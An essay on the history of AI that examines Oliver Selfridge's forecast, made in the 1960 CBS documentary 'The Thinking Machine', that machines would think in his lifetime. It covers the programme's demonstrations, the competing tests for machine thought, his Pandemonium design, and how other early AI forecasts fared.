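# Oliver Selfridge's television forecast that machines will think "in our lifetime"

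## The programme and what Selfridge said

"The Thinking Machine" is a television documentary about computers and artificial intelligence that the American network CBS broadcast on 26 October 1960. CBS made it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an episode of the series "Tomorrow". The host opened by asking whether machines can really think, and the scientists who answered on camera disagreed. Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, was among the most confident and was convinced that "machines can and will think in our lifetime".

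Artificial intelligence was then a young field, whose name dates from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, four years earlier. Selfridge's forecast has no exact deadline and no agreed test, so whether he was right depends a good deal on what he meant by "think" and whose lifetime he had in mind. His own work and the machines CBS showed that evening are the best available guide to what people in his position meant by those words.

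Selfridge (1926–2008) was a Londoner from the family that founded the department store on Oxford Street. In 2006 Phil Husbands recorded his memories of his career in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*. He entered MIT at sixteen, graduated in mathematics at nineteen, and returned after a spell in the navy as a graduate student under Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He shared rooms with Jerome Lettvin, who studied the nervous system, and Walter Pitts, who had shown with Warren McCulloch in 1943 how a network of simplified nerve cells could compute. At Lincoln Laboratory he first helped to build a secret radio system that resisted jamming. In 1953 he met Marvin Minsky, later one of the best-known figures in artificial intelligence, and in 1955 they ran a session on machine intelligence at a computer conference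 in Los Angeles, a year before Dartmouth. Selfridge's own paper at the conference was about pattern recognition. His early work on the subject dealt with problems such as how a machine could recognise a square from its lines and corners, and how it could find a line against a noisy background. In 1958 he presented Pandemonium, a design for a pattern recogniser that learns. By the time CBS filmed him, he had spent several years trying to build small parts of a thinking machine.

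### The broadcast

The screen actor David Wayne hosted the programme and represented the worried layman. In the opening, transcribed in MIT's *CBS's Tomorrow—"The Thinking Machine" (Excerpt)*, he tells viewers that the digital computer may turn out to matter more than the atomic bomb. His guide was Jerome Wiesner, director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. (The catalogue entry for Computer History Museum's *The Thinking Machine, from the "Tomorrow" documentary series* lists Wiesner as president of MIT, but he took that post later.) Wiesner told the audience that computing would start a revolution that would change the face of the earth.

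The programme surrounds their conversation with filmed demonstrations, scenes from old films and short statements by scientists. The speakers MIT lists include Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory; Lettvin, Selfridge's old roommate; Douglas Ross, an MIT programmer; Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play checkers; and Bärbel Inhelder, who studied how children think. A good part of the hour is about frogs, ducks and children, because the producers wanted to compare what machines do with what living things do. MIT Museum's *The Thinking Machine* gives the surviving film's length as 53 minutes and 15 seconds, which fits an hour's slot on a commercial network.

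The programme aired on 26 October 1960, according to Lint Trap of History's *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (2025), which cites Frederick Guidry's preview in the *Christian Science Monitor* of 19 October 1960. That preview puts the year beyond reasonable doubt. Many people date the programme to 1961 because CBS made it for MIT's centennial, which fell in that year, and MIT files the film accordingly. The programme can also be confused with a later one of the same name, an episode on the history of artificial intelligence. COIT's *The Machine That Changed the World* describes the 1992 series by the Boston station WGBH and the BBC in which it was the fourth episode.

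Guidry expected viewers to be interested in the show. They had been curious about computers since 1952, when CBS used a UNIVAC to analyse the returns on election night. He also joked that cynics might suspect machines already produced most of television's Westerns and situation comedies, a remark related to the programme's most famous demonstration.

Critics liked the programme, and people then mostly forgot it, according to harrymcc (2019) in *CBS and MIT's 1960 Documentary On AI Is a Gem*. In that Slashdot post, harrymcc, an editor at the magazine *Fast Company*, was announcing an article there. The film has since found new viewers through online video, mostly in fragments. On 2 October 2025, the podcast *The Last Invention* played clips from it in an episode tracing a history from wartime codebreaking to ChatGPT. StationLM's *EP 2* (2025) summarises the episode.

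### The statements

Two scientists speak in the opening minute, straight after Wayne warns that even the experts argue about thinking machines. The first does not believe "that we can say yet that machines do think", and he will not agree that a machine thinks until he sees "genuinely new things" come out of it. The second confidently expects that within "10 or 15 years" the laboratories will produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

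MIT labels the two men only as scientists 1 and 2. The second is probably Shannon. Boing Boing's *Claude Shannon, Jerome Wiesner and Oliver Selfridge in a 1960s AI documentary* (2016) names those three men as speakers in a short excerpt, and Shannon was certainly in the film, but neither fact shows that he said this line. Whoever said it made a much riskier forecast than Selfridge did. He named a machine that any viewer could picture and a period ending by 1975 at the latest, and no such robot existed by then.

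The sceptic's position is milder than it first sounds, because he said "yet". He was describing the machines of 1960 and stating what would change his mind, and he did not rule out a machine that thinks in 1980 or 2000. Selfridge could have accepted all of this and still made his forecast. They might have disagreed about the standard, since much of what people do when they think (adding up a bill, recognising a letter, planning a route) produces nothing new.

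A third answer comes early in the programme. According to Video Highlight's *The History of Artificial Intelligence [Documentary]*, a machine-made summary of a compilation that includes the whole film, the speaker says the question is hard because we know so little about thought processes, but that machines already do many things we would call thinking if a human did them. The summary doesn't name the speaker, who is most likely Wiesner, since his job in the programme was to answer this kind of question from Wayne. The answer poses a problem for any forecast that machines will think, because if a machine thinks whenever it does something that would count as thinking in a person, some machines were already thinking in 1960.

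Selfridge makes two claims in this sentence. The first, that machines "can" think, is about what is possible, and plenty of philosophers would have disputed it then and would now. The second, that they "will" do so "in our lifetime", is about the pace of engineering. Someone who thought the brain was a kind of machine, but a hopelessly complicated one, could accept the first claim and reject the second. Selfridge said he was convinced of both.

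It is harder to establish whether he qualified the forecast when he made it. Video Highlight also summarises the 1992 episode, in which a speaker says he is "convinced that machines could think". He means that computers will do things we consider thinking, not that machines will behave like humans or that we will have trouble telling a person from a robot. The summary names the speaker as Hubert Dreyfus, which can hardly be right, because Dreyfus was the philosopher best known for arguing that artificial intelligence would fail. The speaker may be Selfridge, since the opening words are very close to his and a history of the field might well have reused the old CBS footage. But that resemblance is the only evidence, so these qualifications should not be attributed to Selfridge unless someone confirms that he is the speaker.

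### The demonstrations

Most of the hour was given to demonstrations, and the first machine shown did work close to Selfridge's own. After a sequence on how children learn their letters, often by copying and getting them wrong, a computer was tested on the alphabet. It identified a "W" correctly after some difficulty. The computer compared each new letter with those it had already been shown, and its success rate rose as it gathered more information about each one. This improvement from examples was real learning in the sense that mattered to Selfridge, but it was narrow. People had chosen the alphabet as the subject and decided how the machine should compare two shapes, and the machine did not go on to use the letters for anything, as a child does.

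The programme then showed a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A volunteer called Barbara struggled with it before finding the answer, while a Professor Simon (presumably Herbert Simon, who was then writing programs to imitate human problem-solving) recorded her steps. A computer reached the same solution by first trying the moves that looked most promising under the rules its programmers had given it. Barbara may have worked in roughly the same way.

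The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the puzzle in its usual form, with three of each and a boat for two, has only a handful of shortest solutions. Two solvers can easily reach the same one by quite different methods. Similar false starts would be evidence that they work alike, which is presumably why Simon wanted a record of the steps as well as the result. The programme also included a warning that studying how computers solve problems may teach us about thought, but that it is dangerous to assume the nervous system works like a computer.

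Samuel's checkers program was the strongest evidence for Selfridge's view. Samuel, who worked at IBM, had chosen the game as a way to study machine learning, and the film shows a man playing against his computer. According to ACMI, an Australian film archive that holds a print, the computer wins. The program looked several moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It adjusted the weights according to how play developed, and it stored positions it had met to avoid working them out again. In 1959 Samuel had reported that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. This refutes the common objection that a computer can never do more than its programmer knows how to do. But Samuel still supplied the rules, most of the features and the goal of winning, and the program's skill was limited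 to checkers.

People remember the programme mainly for its Western. Wayne and his guide were discussing whether a computer could do anything original, and the answer was a short play about a sheriff and a robber, printed out by the TX-0, an early transistor computer at MIT. Computer History Museum's *Generative AI* credits Ross with helping to program it. Ross argued on camera that intelligent behaviour is behaviour that obeys rules, and that a programmer who can state the rules of a Western can therefore get a computer to write one.

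The program first needed a record of the scene. A human playwright who has put a gun in the robber's hand, and the robber in the corner, knows that the gun is in the corner too. A computer has to be programmed to make that connection, and much of the labour went into keeping track of where everybody and everything was. A second set of rules used this record to pick out the actions that would be reasonable at that moment. The sheriff's options, for example, depended on whether he could see the robber. The program then selected one of these actions, partly by chance, printed it as the next line, updated its record and repeated the process. The element of chance made the machine a writer of sorts, because it printed a different play on each run instead of reproducing a stored script.

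The cleverest part of the program was how it handled drinking. It counted the drinks each character had taken and used the count to calculate what Ross called an "inebriation factor". This changed the rules, so that a robber who had been drinking no longer chose his actions as a sober one would. The drinking also influenced how the shootout went. Lint Trap of History, whose author shows the clip to students, singles this out as one of the film's surprises. CBS had actors perform a few of the scripts, which must have helped the scripts a good deal, because an actor who reaches for a glass looks as if he wants a drink, which the script alone doesn't convey.

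The plays met the sceptic's demand for something new, but only in a thin sense. Nobody had written them beforehand, and Ross could not have told anyone which one would come out next. Early events also had later consequences, which a machine shuffling stock sentences at random would not have managed. But the programmers had supplied every action, borrowing from existing Westerns, and only the order was new. Guidry's joke applies here, because the team had picked a kind of story so formulaic that a few rules could produce a passable example. The same method would have failed with a play in which the characters had to surprise each other. It was also fragile, and the broadcast included an admission that writing such a program was a matter of trial and error, that there was much computers did not know, and that sometimes they simply did not work.

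In the animal experiments, Lettvin recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while he moved a small metal disc about with a magnet, and found that each kind of fibre responded to only one sort of thing. Some responded to sharp edges. Others responded to small moving objects and were, in effect, bug detectors, which could explain why a frog surrounded by dead flies does not eat them. Selfridge contributed to this work, at least indirectly. He told Husbands that he and Lettvin discussed it regularly and that each had acknowledged the other in print, since detecting edges in a frog's eye and detecting them in a pattern-recognising machine are much the same idea. The programme concluded that people and animals, too, are born with built-in rules. If so, following rules is no reason to deny that a machine can think, though it does not show that it can. The programme also said that the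 neurophysiologists saw more differences than similarities between computers and living nervous systems.

According to the programme, TX-2, the very large computer at Lincoln Laboratory, had about 2.5 million memory units, a tiny fraction of the number of elements in a human brain. A few years later, after looking closely at the same body of research, the journalist Burck (1964) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, that the researchers' achievements were ingenious enough to explain why people so readily made sweeping projections from them. But he added that a "colossal job" remained, since even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction. In the same passage, he turned to Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser on the complexity of intelligence in the higher animals.

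## What would count as a machine that thinks

In 1960 the field had no agreed definition of thinking. Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that there was "of course, no generally accepted theory" of intelligence, and he sorted the field's problems under five headings: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. People were using at least four tests of whether a machine thinks, and these give different answers about the same machine, so the forecast could come true by one test and fail by another. It also matters whether the question is if machines can think or if they will.

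### "Can" and "will"

The British mathematician Alan Turing had published an argument for "can" ten years earlier. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), considered machines that jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions, which clicks round once a second unless somebody holds a lever. A small table describes this wheel completely, because it lists which position follows from each position and each setting of the lever. A computer that stores the table can look up each next step and so mimic the wheel. Given enough storage and speed, the same computer can mimic any other machine of this kind, including ones with vastly more states. (Turing put the computer then running at Manchester at about 2 to the power of 165,000.)

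If the brain were a discrete-state machine, one that jumps between distinct states, some computer could in principle match what it does. Turing granted that the nervous system works continuously instead, but he thought a digital computer could still approximate it closely enough that someone who saw only the answers would not notice the difference. This is plausible, but he did not prove it. A critic can also accept it and still deny that matching a brain's answers amounts to thinking.

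Even if the argument works, it leaves open whether machines will think, as Selfridge was well aware. In a paper that Burck quoted in 1964, Selfridge and John Kelly of Bell Laboratories compared researchers like themselves to pioneers at the edge of a new continent, who had so far tested their axes on twigs. In principle they could cut down any tree, but trees several miles thick "will take discouragingly long", and the continent might be two light-years across. They did not see a "river of molten lava", meaning an obstacle that would show at a glance that they had the wrong tools.

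This passage is much more cautious than the sentence CBS broadcast. Burck reports that Kelly and Selfridge disagreed about almost everything, so it is probably a compromise, and Selfridge on his own may have been more hopeful. But it suggests that he was confident machines "can" think because he saw no barrier to it, and that he had no comparable reason for saying they "will".

### Doing the task, and passing for a person

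Most researchers of the time would have accepted the task test, under which a machine thinks if it does things that we call thinking when people do them. Burck described the goal of the whole field in nearly these words, and a speaker in the programme took the same view. BASEBALL, a program at Selfridge's own laboratory that answered questions in English about American League teams, passes this test, because a person who works out such an answer from a table of results is thinking, if only a little. But a question on any other subject would have revealed that BASEBALL was a machine, and it did not improve with practice.

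The usual complaint about the task test is that it is too easy to pass. A clerk has to think to add up a column of figures, so a desk calculator passes. Another complaint is that the test covers only whether a machine does the task, not how. Samuel said that his checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. If thinking depends partly on how one reaches the answer, a machine can do the task without thinking. A defender of the test can answer the first complaint by requiring many tasks instead of one. The most demanding version would require human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

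Turing wanted to avoid arguing about the word "think." If we settle its meaning by looking at how people use it, he wrote, we answer the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed a game instead. In its first form, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man, and the game comes close to the imitation test as people now know it, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot reliably tell it from a person in written conversation.

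Typing separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine isn't marked down for not looking human. The machine also has to hide some of its strengths. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, then takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a machine would need to make mistakes like this to pass as human.

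Turing saw that the imitation game could be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and it would then lose. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play well anyway. Winning is therefore meant to be enough to count as thinking, though a machine that loses may still think. He regarded the original question, whether machines can think, as "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and instead forecast how well machines would play the game by a given date.

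Turing's paper remained respected after his death in 1954, and Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought* with it. No machine of the period came anywhere near passing his test, so we have to imagine one that passes it but fails a different test. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could occur within, say, an hour, and looks up what to type next. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build it, but if it existed, it would fool the questioner without learning anything or producing anything its makers had not already written down. Most people's reaction is that this machine does not think, which is awkward for the view that passing Turing's test is enough.

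### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a closed room with a supply of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

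One reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only a component, like a computer's processor, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the reply don't think this helps him. A man who had memorised a rule book rich enough for fluent Chinese would be running an enormously complicated system, and his report that he understands nothing may be no better evidence about that system than the state of a single nerve cell is about a person. Showing that a part doesn't understand doesn't establish that the whole doesn't. That seems right as a criticism of Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the whole system understands, and the dispute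 has stayed roughly there.

Many people who never read Searle shared the doubt. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) noted that even "computer experts" were saying that machines would never really think, and he granted that a computer obeys its commands without any idea of what is happening. If "think" in Selfridge's sentence includes understanding in Searle's sense, no machine's performance could show that Selfridge was right. That would make the forecast useless, which is a reason to doubt that he meant "think" in that sense.

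### Novelty and learning

Sceptics have demanded that machines produce something new since at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had no pretensions to originate anything. Enthusiasts cared about novelty too. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon treated creativity as a kind of problem-solving marked by novelty, unconventionality, persistence and the ability to formulate very difficult problems.

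Their own Logic Theory Program is the best case from the period. In 1956 it began finding proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. At least one proof was shorter and more elegant than the one in the book, and nobody had put it into the machine. On a fair reading, the program passed the novelty test at least once, in one small field, though it would have failed the imitation game immediately because it could not hold a conversation.

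It is hard to say how new a machine's output must be, and in what way. A machine that prints random digits will soon print a string that nobody has seen before, so the novelty has to be worth something, and somebody has to judge that. Burck argued that a researcher cannot get anything original out of a machine until he has "painstakingly instructed it how to be original", so the credit seems to belong to the researcher. But a composer's teacher also instructs her pupil, sometimes painstakingly, and we don't credit her with the pupil's symphonies. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time.

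Selfridge emphasised the learning test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it improves from its own experience. Samuel's checkers program passes it. So does the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built at Cornell, and which got better at recognising letters and numbers as successful responses strengthened its connections. Neither could have held a conversation. BASEBALL could answer questions in English but could not learn, so passing one test does not imply passing the other.

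Learning is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. In 1957 the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient, H.M., who could form almost no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery. He could still talk sensibly and follow an argument as long as he kept his mind on it, and it would be unreasonable to say that he had stopped thinking. A device that adjusts a single setting until it works better has improved from experience, but few people would call it intelligent. The learning test is more persuasive as an account of what a machine would need to acquire many abilities, which is how Selfridge used it.

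### Pandemonium

Selfridge (1959) published the design in *Pandemonium*, a year after presenting it at a symposium in Teddington, near London. He named it after the capital of the demons in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He aimed it at problems that nobody can specify adequately in advance, such as reading. He and Neisser later wrote, in a passage that Burck quotes, that when a person recognises a letter, the basis of the classification is often "unknown even to himself". A programmer who cannot say how he recognises an A cannot write the rule for a machine, so the machine has to get it from examples.

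Selfridge called the parts of the machine demons and arranged them in layers. The bottom layer holds the image. Above it are feature units, each of which measures how strongly one feature, such as a horizontal bar, appears in the image. The next layer has one category unit for each letter. A category unit multiplies each feature unit's output by a weight, which represents how much that feature counts towards its letter, and adds up the results. Selfridge pictured the category units as shrieking demons, with a last demon at the top that picks the loudest.

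Suppose the machine has to tell A from H using three features: a crossbar, strokes that meet at the top, and upright sides. Somebody writes an A carelessly, with sides that are nearly upright and barely meet. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Report | Weight for A | Weight for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Strokes meet at the top | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Upright sides | 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
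| Weighted total | | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The A unit's total is 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.7, or 4.2. The H unit's total is 4.8, so the machine wrongly answers H. Raising the weight that the A unit gives to strokes meeting at the top from 3 to 5 increases its total to 2 + 2.5 + 0.7, or 5.2. This is higher than 4.8, so the machine correctly answers A.

A change that fixes one mistake can cause another, so the machine also has to try the new weight on other letters. An H whose sides lean inwards might give reports of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9. The H unit's total is then 5.6 and the A unit's, with the new weight, is 5.4, so the machine still answers H. If the weight had gone up to 6, the A unit's total would have been 5.9 and the machine would have misread the letter. Selfridge's method was a form of hill-climbing, in which the machine makes small changes to the weights, keeps the ones that improve the score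 over many examples, and repeats the process.

This is one reason he wanted many units working side by side. He argued that handling the data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and that a collection of nearly independent parts is easier to modify than a machine in which every part affects every other. In the example, changing a weight in the A unit did not affect the H unit's total, so it was easy to see the effect of the change.

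However, adjusting weights cannot make up for a missing feature. An O and a Q differ only in the tail, and none of the three units detects tails. The units would respond identically to both letters, so no set of weights could separate them. Somebody has to supply a fourth feature, or the machine has to find one. Selfridge's paper proposed that the machine discard the feature units that contribute least and make new ones by altering or combining the rest. If that had worked well, the machine's success would have depended much less on the programmer.

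Selfridge was modest about Pandemonium. He said that many people had been trying and failing to build a typewriter that takes dictation, and he did not suggest that Pandemonium could learn to do it just by listening. He claimed that the design did not, on paper, seem to have the same built-in limits as many earlier proposals. Nearly fifty years later he told Husbands that Pandemonium was a powerful idea that people liked, "but nobody uses it".

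### What Selfridge meant by "think"

Two months before the broadcast, Selfridge and Neisser published *Pattern Recognition by Machine*. Scientific American (1960) summarised it on the contents page as finding "not much doubt that computers can think", though they still could not perceive. Selfridge and Neisser open by asking whether a machine can think, and answer that it certainly can, since programs already played chess and checkers and proved theorems. It bothered them that these programs could not pick out from their surroundings the things they were to work on. Computers could prove theorems but could not follow a simple spoken instruction, though a child understands speech long before she can prove anything. The article ends by pointing out that no existing program could devise its own features, so each was limited by its programmer's ingenuity. Pandemonium had tried to solve this problem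 on paper.

By the task test, Selfridge believed in August that machines were already thinking, yet in October he forecast that they would. Perhaps he was only being emphatic for viewers who doubted that machines could think at all, and meant that machines would go on thinking as they already did. The forecast would then have been true when he made it. More likely, he used "think" more strictly on television and had in mind what the article said was missing, because it would be odd to say "in our lifetime" about something that had already happened.

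His later definition is similar. In 2006 he told Husbands that artificial intelligence is about getting computers "to exhibit the intellectual powers of a person", which he said covered a vast range of things, "so to me the deep key is learning". This is a broad form of the task test, with learning as the means of passing it. He thought learning showed up in what one does, in cognition and in the memory of experience. He added that it is hard to think of anything people don't do better the second time, or of any computer task that the computer does. An interview given 46 years after the forecast is weak evidence of what he meant by "think", but he had already built his 1958 design around learning, so he seems not to have changed his mind about that.

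The other two tests fit him less well. A program can get better at reading handwriting without fooling anybody into taking it for a person, and without producing anything that would have impressed the sceptic. (Devising its own features would be a kind of novelty, but Selfridge wanted it for the sake of better recognition.)

The most natural reading is that Selfridge expected machines to do many of the things people do by thinking, and to get better at them through experience, without a programmer having to choose every feature. He never said how many things. One is too few, since the programme already showed a computer learning the alphabet. Requiring all of them, which would be human-level AI, fits his 2006 definition but is a stricter requirement than "think" normally implies.

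## The deadline, and other forecasts of the time

Selfridge did not say whose lifetime he meant by "our lifetime". If he meant his own, the deadline was his death in 2008. It was about 1997 if he meant the normal lifespan of a man his age, and it is still decades away if he meant the lives of the people watching.

### Three deadlines

Selfridge was 34 when CBS broadcast the programme, and he died on 3 December 2008, according to a note added to Husbands' interview with him. If he meant his own life, machines had 48 years to start thinking. This reading sets an exact deadline but makes the forecast depend on how long he lived. If he had died in a car crash in 1961, the forecast would have failed within months, but nobody would have thought less of his judgement about machines.

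It seems fairer to ask how long a man of 34 could expect to live. In the National Center for Health Statistics' *Life Table for Total Males* (1964), 93,097 of every 100,000 American boys reach 34, and they live another 3,431,777 years in total. That is an average of 36.86 years each, which takes Selfridge to 1997. The table assumes that the death rates of 1959–61 never change. The Center's *United States Life Tables* (1964) includes a warning that life expectancy is misleading as a forecast, since death rates do change. Death rates fell, so men of his generation lived rather longer than the table suggests. Even at the old rates, about one in five men of 34 would reach 82, the age at which Selfridge died.

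On the third and most generous reading, "our" includes everyone watching Selfridge on a national network, even children. By the same tables, a ten-year-old girl could expect to live another 65 years, to 2026. Many viewers her age are still alive, and a few will probably live into the 2060s, so on this reading the forecast cannot yet have failed.

An adult who heard Selfridge's forecast in 1960 would hardly have expected to wait a century. The most natural deadline is the end of a normal lifespan for the adults speaking and listening, or roughly the end of the twentieth century. Selfridge's own death is a reasonable outer limit. Both are latest dates, and we can infer little from them about when he expected thinking machines to arrive. He may have had 1970 in mind and said "in our lifetime" to be safe.

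### Forecasts with a date and a test

Other researchers of the period made forecasts that are easier to check. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of several for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to use past forecasts to learn about future ones. The table compares Selfridge's forecast with five others.

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
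|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of typed questions, an average questioner will wrongly identify the machine at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | No program did this by 2000 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Speaker in the programme, probably Shannon, 1960 | Laboratories will produce something close to the robot of science fiction | 1970 to 1975 | No such robot existed by 1975 |
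| Selfridge, 1960 | Machines will think | About 1997, 2008 or still open | Depends on what "think" means |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime"; he died in 2016 | None had by 2016, but "may" allows for that |
| Good, 1962 | A machine will design better machines and set off an explosion in science | 1978 | It did not happen by 1978 |

Four of the other five forecasts are precise enough to check, and all four were wrong. Turing came close on the hardware. He expected computers to store a billion binary digits by about 2000, and an ordinary home computer of that year could. He was too optimistic about what people would be able to program them to do.

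Simon announced the chess forecast in a talk in 1957 and published it with Newell. They predicted it would take ten years, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled the forecast by beating Garry Kasparov, whom a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) ranks among the strongest champions ever. By then the result meant less than the forecasters had expected. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the first researchers thought whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. The forecast had a clear test, but Deep Blue passed it with a program that played superb chess and could do almost nothing else.

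I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing, thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's intelligence would then mainly take many times more money, and reaching a young Newton's only a little more than that. People could teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He called the date a guess and kept changing it. In 1959 he had allowed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" for a useful artificial brain, which gave a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

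Minsky's forecast is the closest to Selfridge's in wording. The two men were almost the same age, and Minsky had worked for Selfridge at Lincoln Laboratory for a couple of summers, so the phrase they shared may have been common among their colleagues. Minsky's forecast went further, because a machine could think without surpassing us in general intelligence, but he said only that machines "may" surpass us, while Selfridge said that they "will" think.

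If Shannon did make the robot forecast, he was bolder on television than elsewhere. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying at a 1961 panel discussion that computers worked very little like brains, and that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer that would be very difficult to invent. In 1963 Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within a decade or two, though he did expect "remarkable advances" from programs that use rules of thumb. Selfridge was also bolder on CBS than in his cautious paper with Kelly. Perhaps both men were more hopeful than they were willing to say in print, or perhaps the producers kept the boldest things they said.

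A study group on the future needs of the US Air Force estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem-solving "of military significance". The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported this estimate in a 1960 paper on partnership between people and computers, which Muehlhauser quotes. The estimate is a version of the task test, because an air force can tell whether a machine is solving its problems. Licklider was less sure of the date, and thought the period in which people and computers worked as partners might last 10 years or 500.

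According to a recollection from 1996, Selfridge also made a forecast that could be checked. He predicted that his machine would beat a strong chess player in five years, but he is not known to have built one that did. If he made the prediction around the time of the programme, other people's programs missed the date too, since none played at that level until the 1970s. The recollection is weak evidence of his exact words because it came decades later. If it is right, Selfridge's dated forecast about chess was as overoptimistic as Simon's.

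Selfridge's television forecast is harder to judge because people can agree on everything machines have done and still disagree about whether they think. In the same talk as the chess forecast, Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". *Will AI Succeed?* quotes him writing in 1995 that computers had been thinking for 35 years and that nobody needed to use the future tense. By Simon's standard, Selfridge's forecast was already true when he made it. McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, thinks the question of whether machines can think remained open through the 1960s, the 1970s and even the 1980s, "until the answer was, Of course".

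Turing had also forecast that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. McCorduck's remark suggests that this came true among her acquaintances. It had not come true generally by 2000, when Searle and many others still contradicted such talk.

### What studies of old forecasts found

Some people distrust any forecast that falls within the forecaster's own life. Shermer (2012), a writer known for debunking, wrote that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off when predictions of superhuman AI and eternal life do so. He would like to hear a futurist name the year 2525 for once. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, had given the name "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007 to a narrower suspicion, that people predict the great event for just before they are due to die, in time for it to save them.

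Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of these, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the estimated death. Forecasters seem to have preferred dates a fixed number of years ahead. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts.

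AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the same collection, cut to 65 forecasts. Forecasters' ages and predicted waits were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1. If people had fitted their dates to the years they had left, the young would have predicted longer waits than the old.

These results count against Kelly's law, but they do less to answer Shermer. A man of 34 who says "twenty years" expects AI well within his lifetime but long before the end of it, so his forecast would pass Armstrong and Sotala's test and still make Shermer suspicious. If almost everyone says twenty or thirty years whatever their age, the correlation will be near zero, yet most forecasters will still expect to live to see AI. They may simply find it hard to imagine research taking much longer than a career, rather than be engaging in wishful thinking.

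Selfridge's forecast would be hard to include in such a test. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. He had to judge whether phrases like "during this century" meant a range or an end date, and "in our lifetime" is ambiguous in the same way. Treating it as a range from 1960 to 1997 gives 1978, the same year as Good's guess. Treating it as an end date gives 1997, the year Selfridge could expect to die, so the forecast would fit Kelly's law perfectly just because of how he phrased it.

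Selfridge does not appear in Armstrong and Sotala's discussion or in AI Impacts' account of the data, and Muehlhauser's main examples of early optimism are Simon, Good and Minsky. Muehlhauser counts only five forecasts in the collection from the earliest AI scientists, too few to show much about how typical Selfridge was of his colleagues.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 forecasts that had already failed, and found that they predicted waits similar to those in the whole collection. They concluded that recent forecasts probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* includes a good objection to this. Suppose that ten years ago some people predicted AI in ten years, others in twenty and others in thirty. Only the first group can have failed by now, so a list of failures will always contain too many short forecasts. The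 same applies to the programme's forecasts. The robot forecast had failed by 1975, when Selfridge's still had at least two decades to run, but his lasted longer because he gave himself more time, which is no evidence that he understood the problem better.

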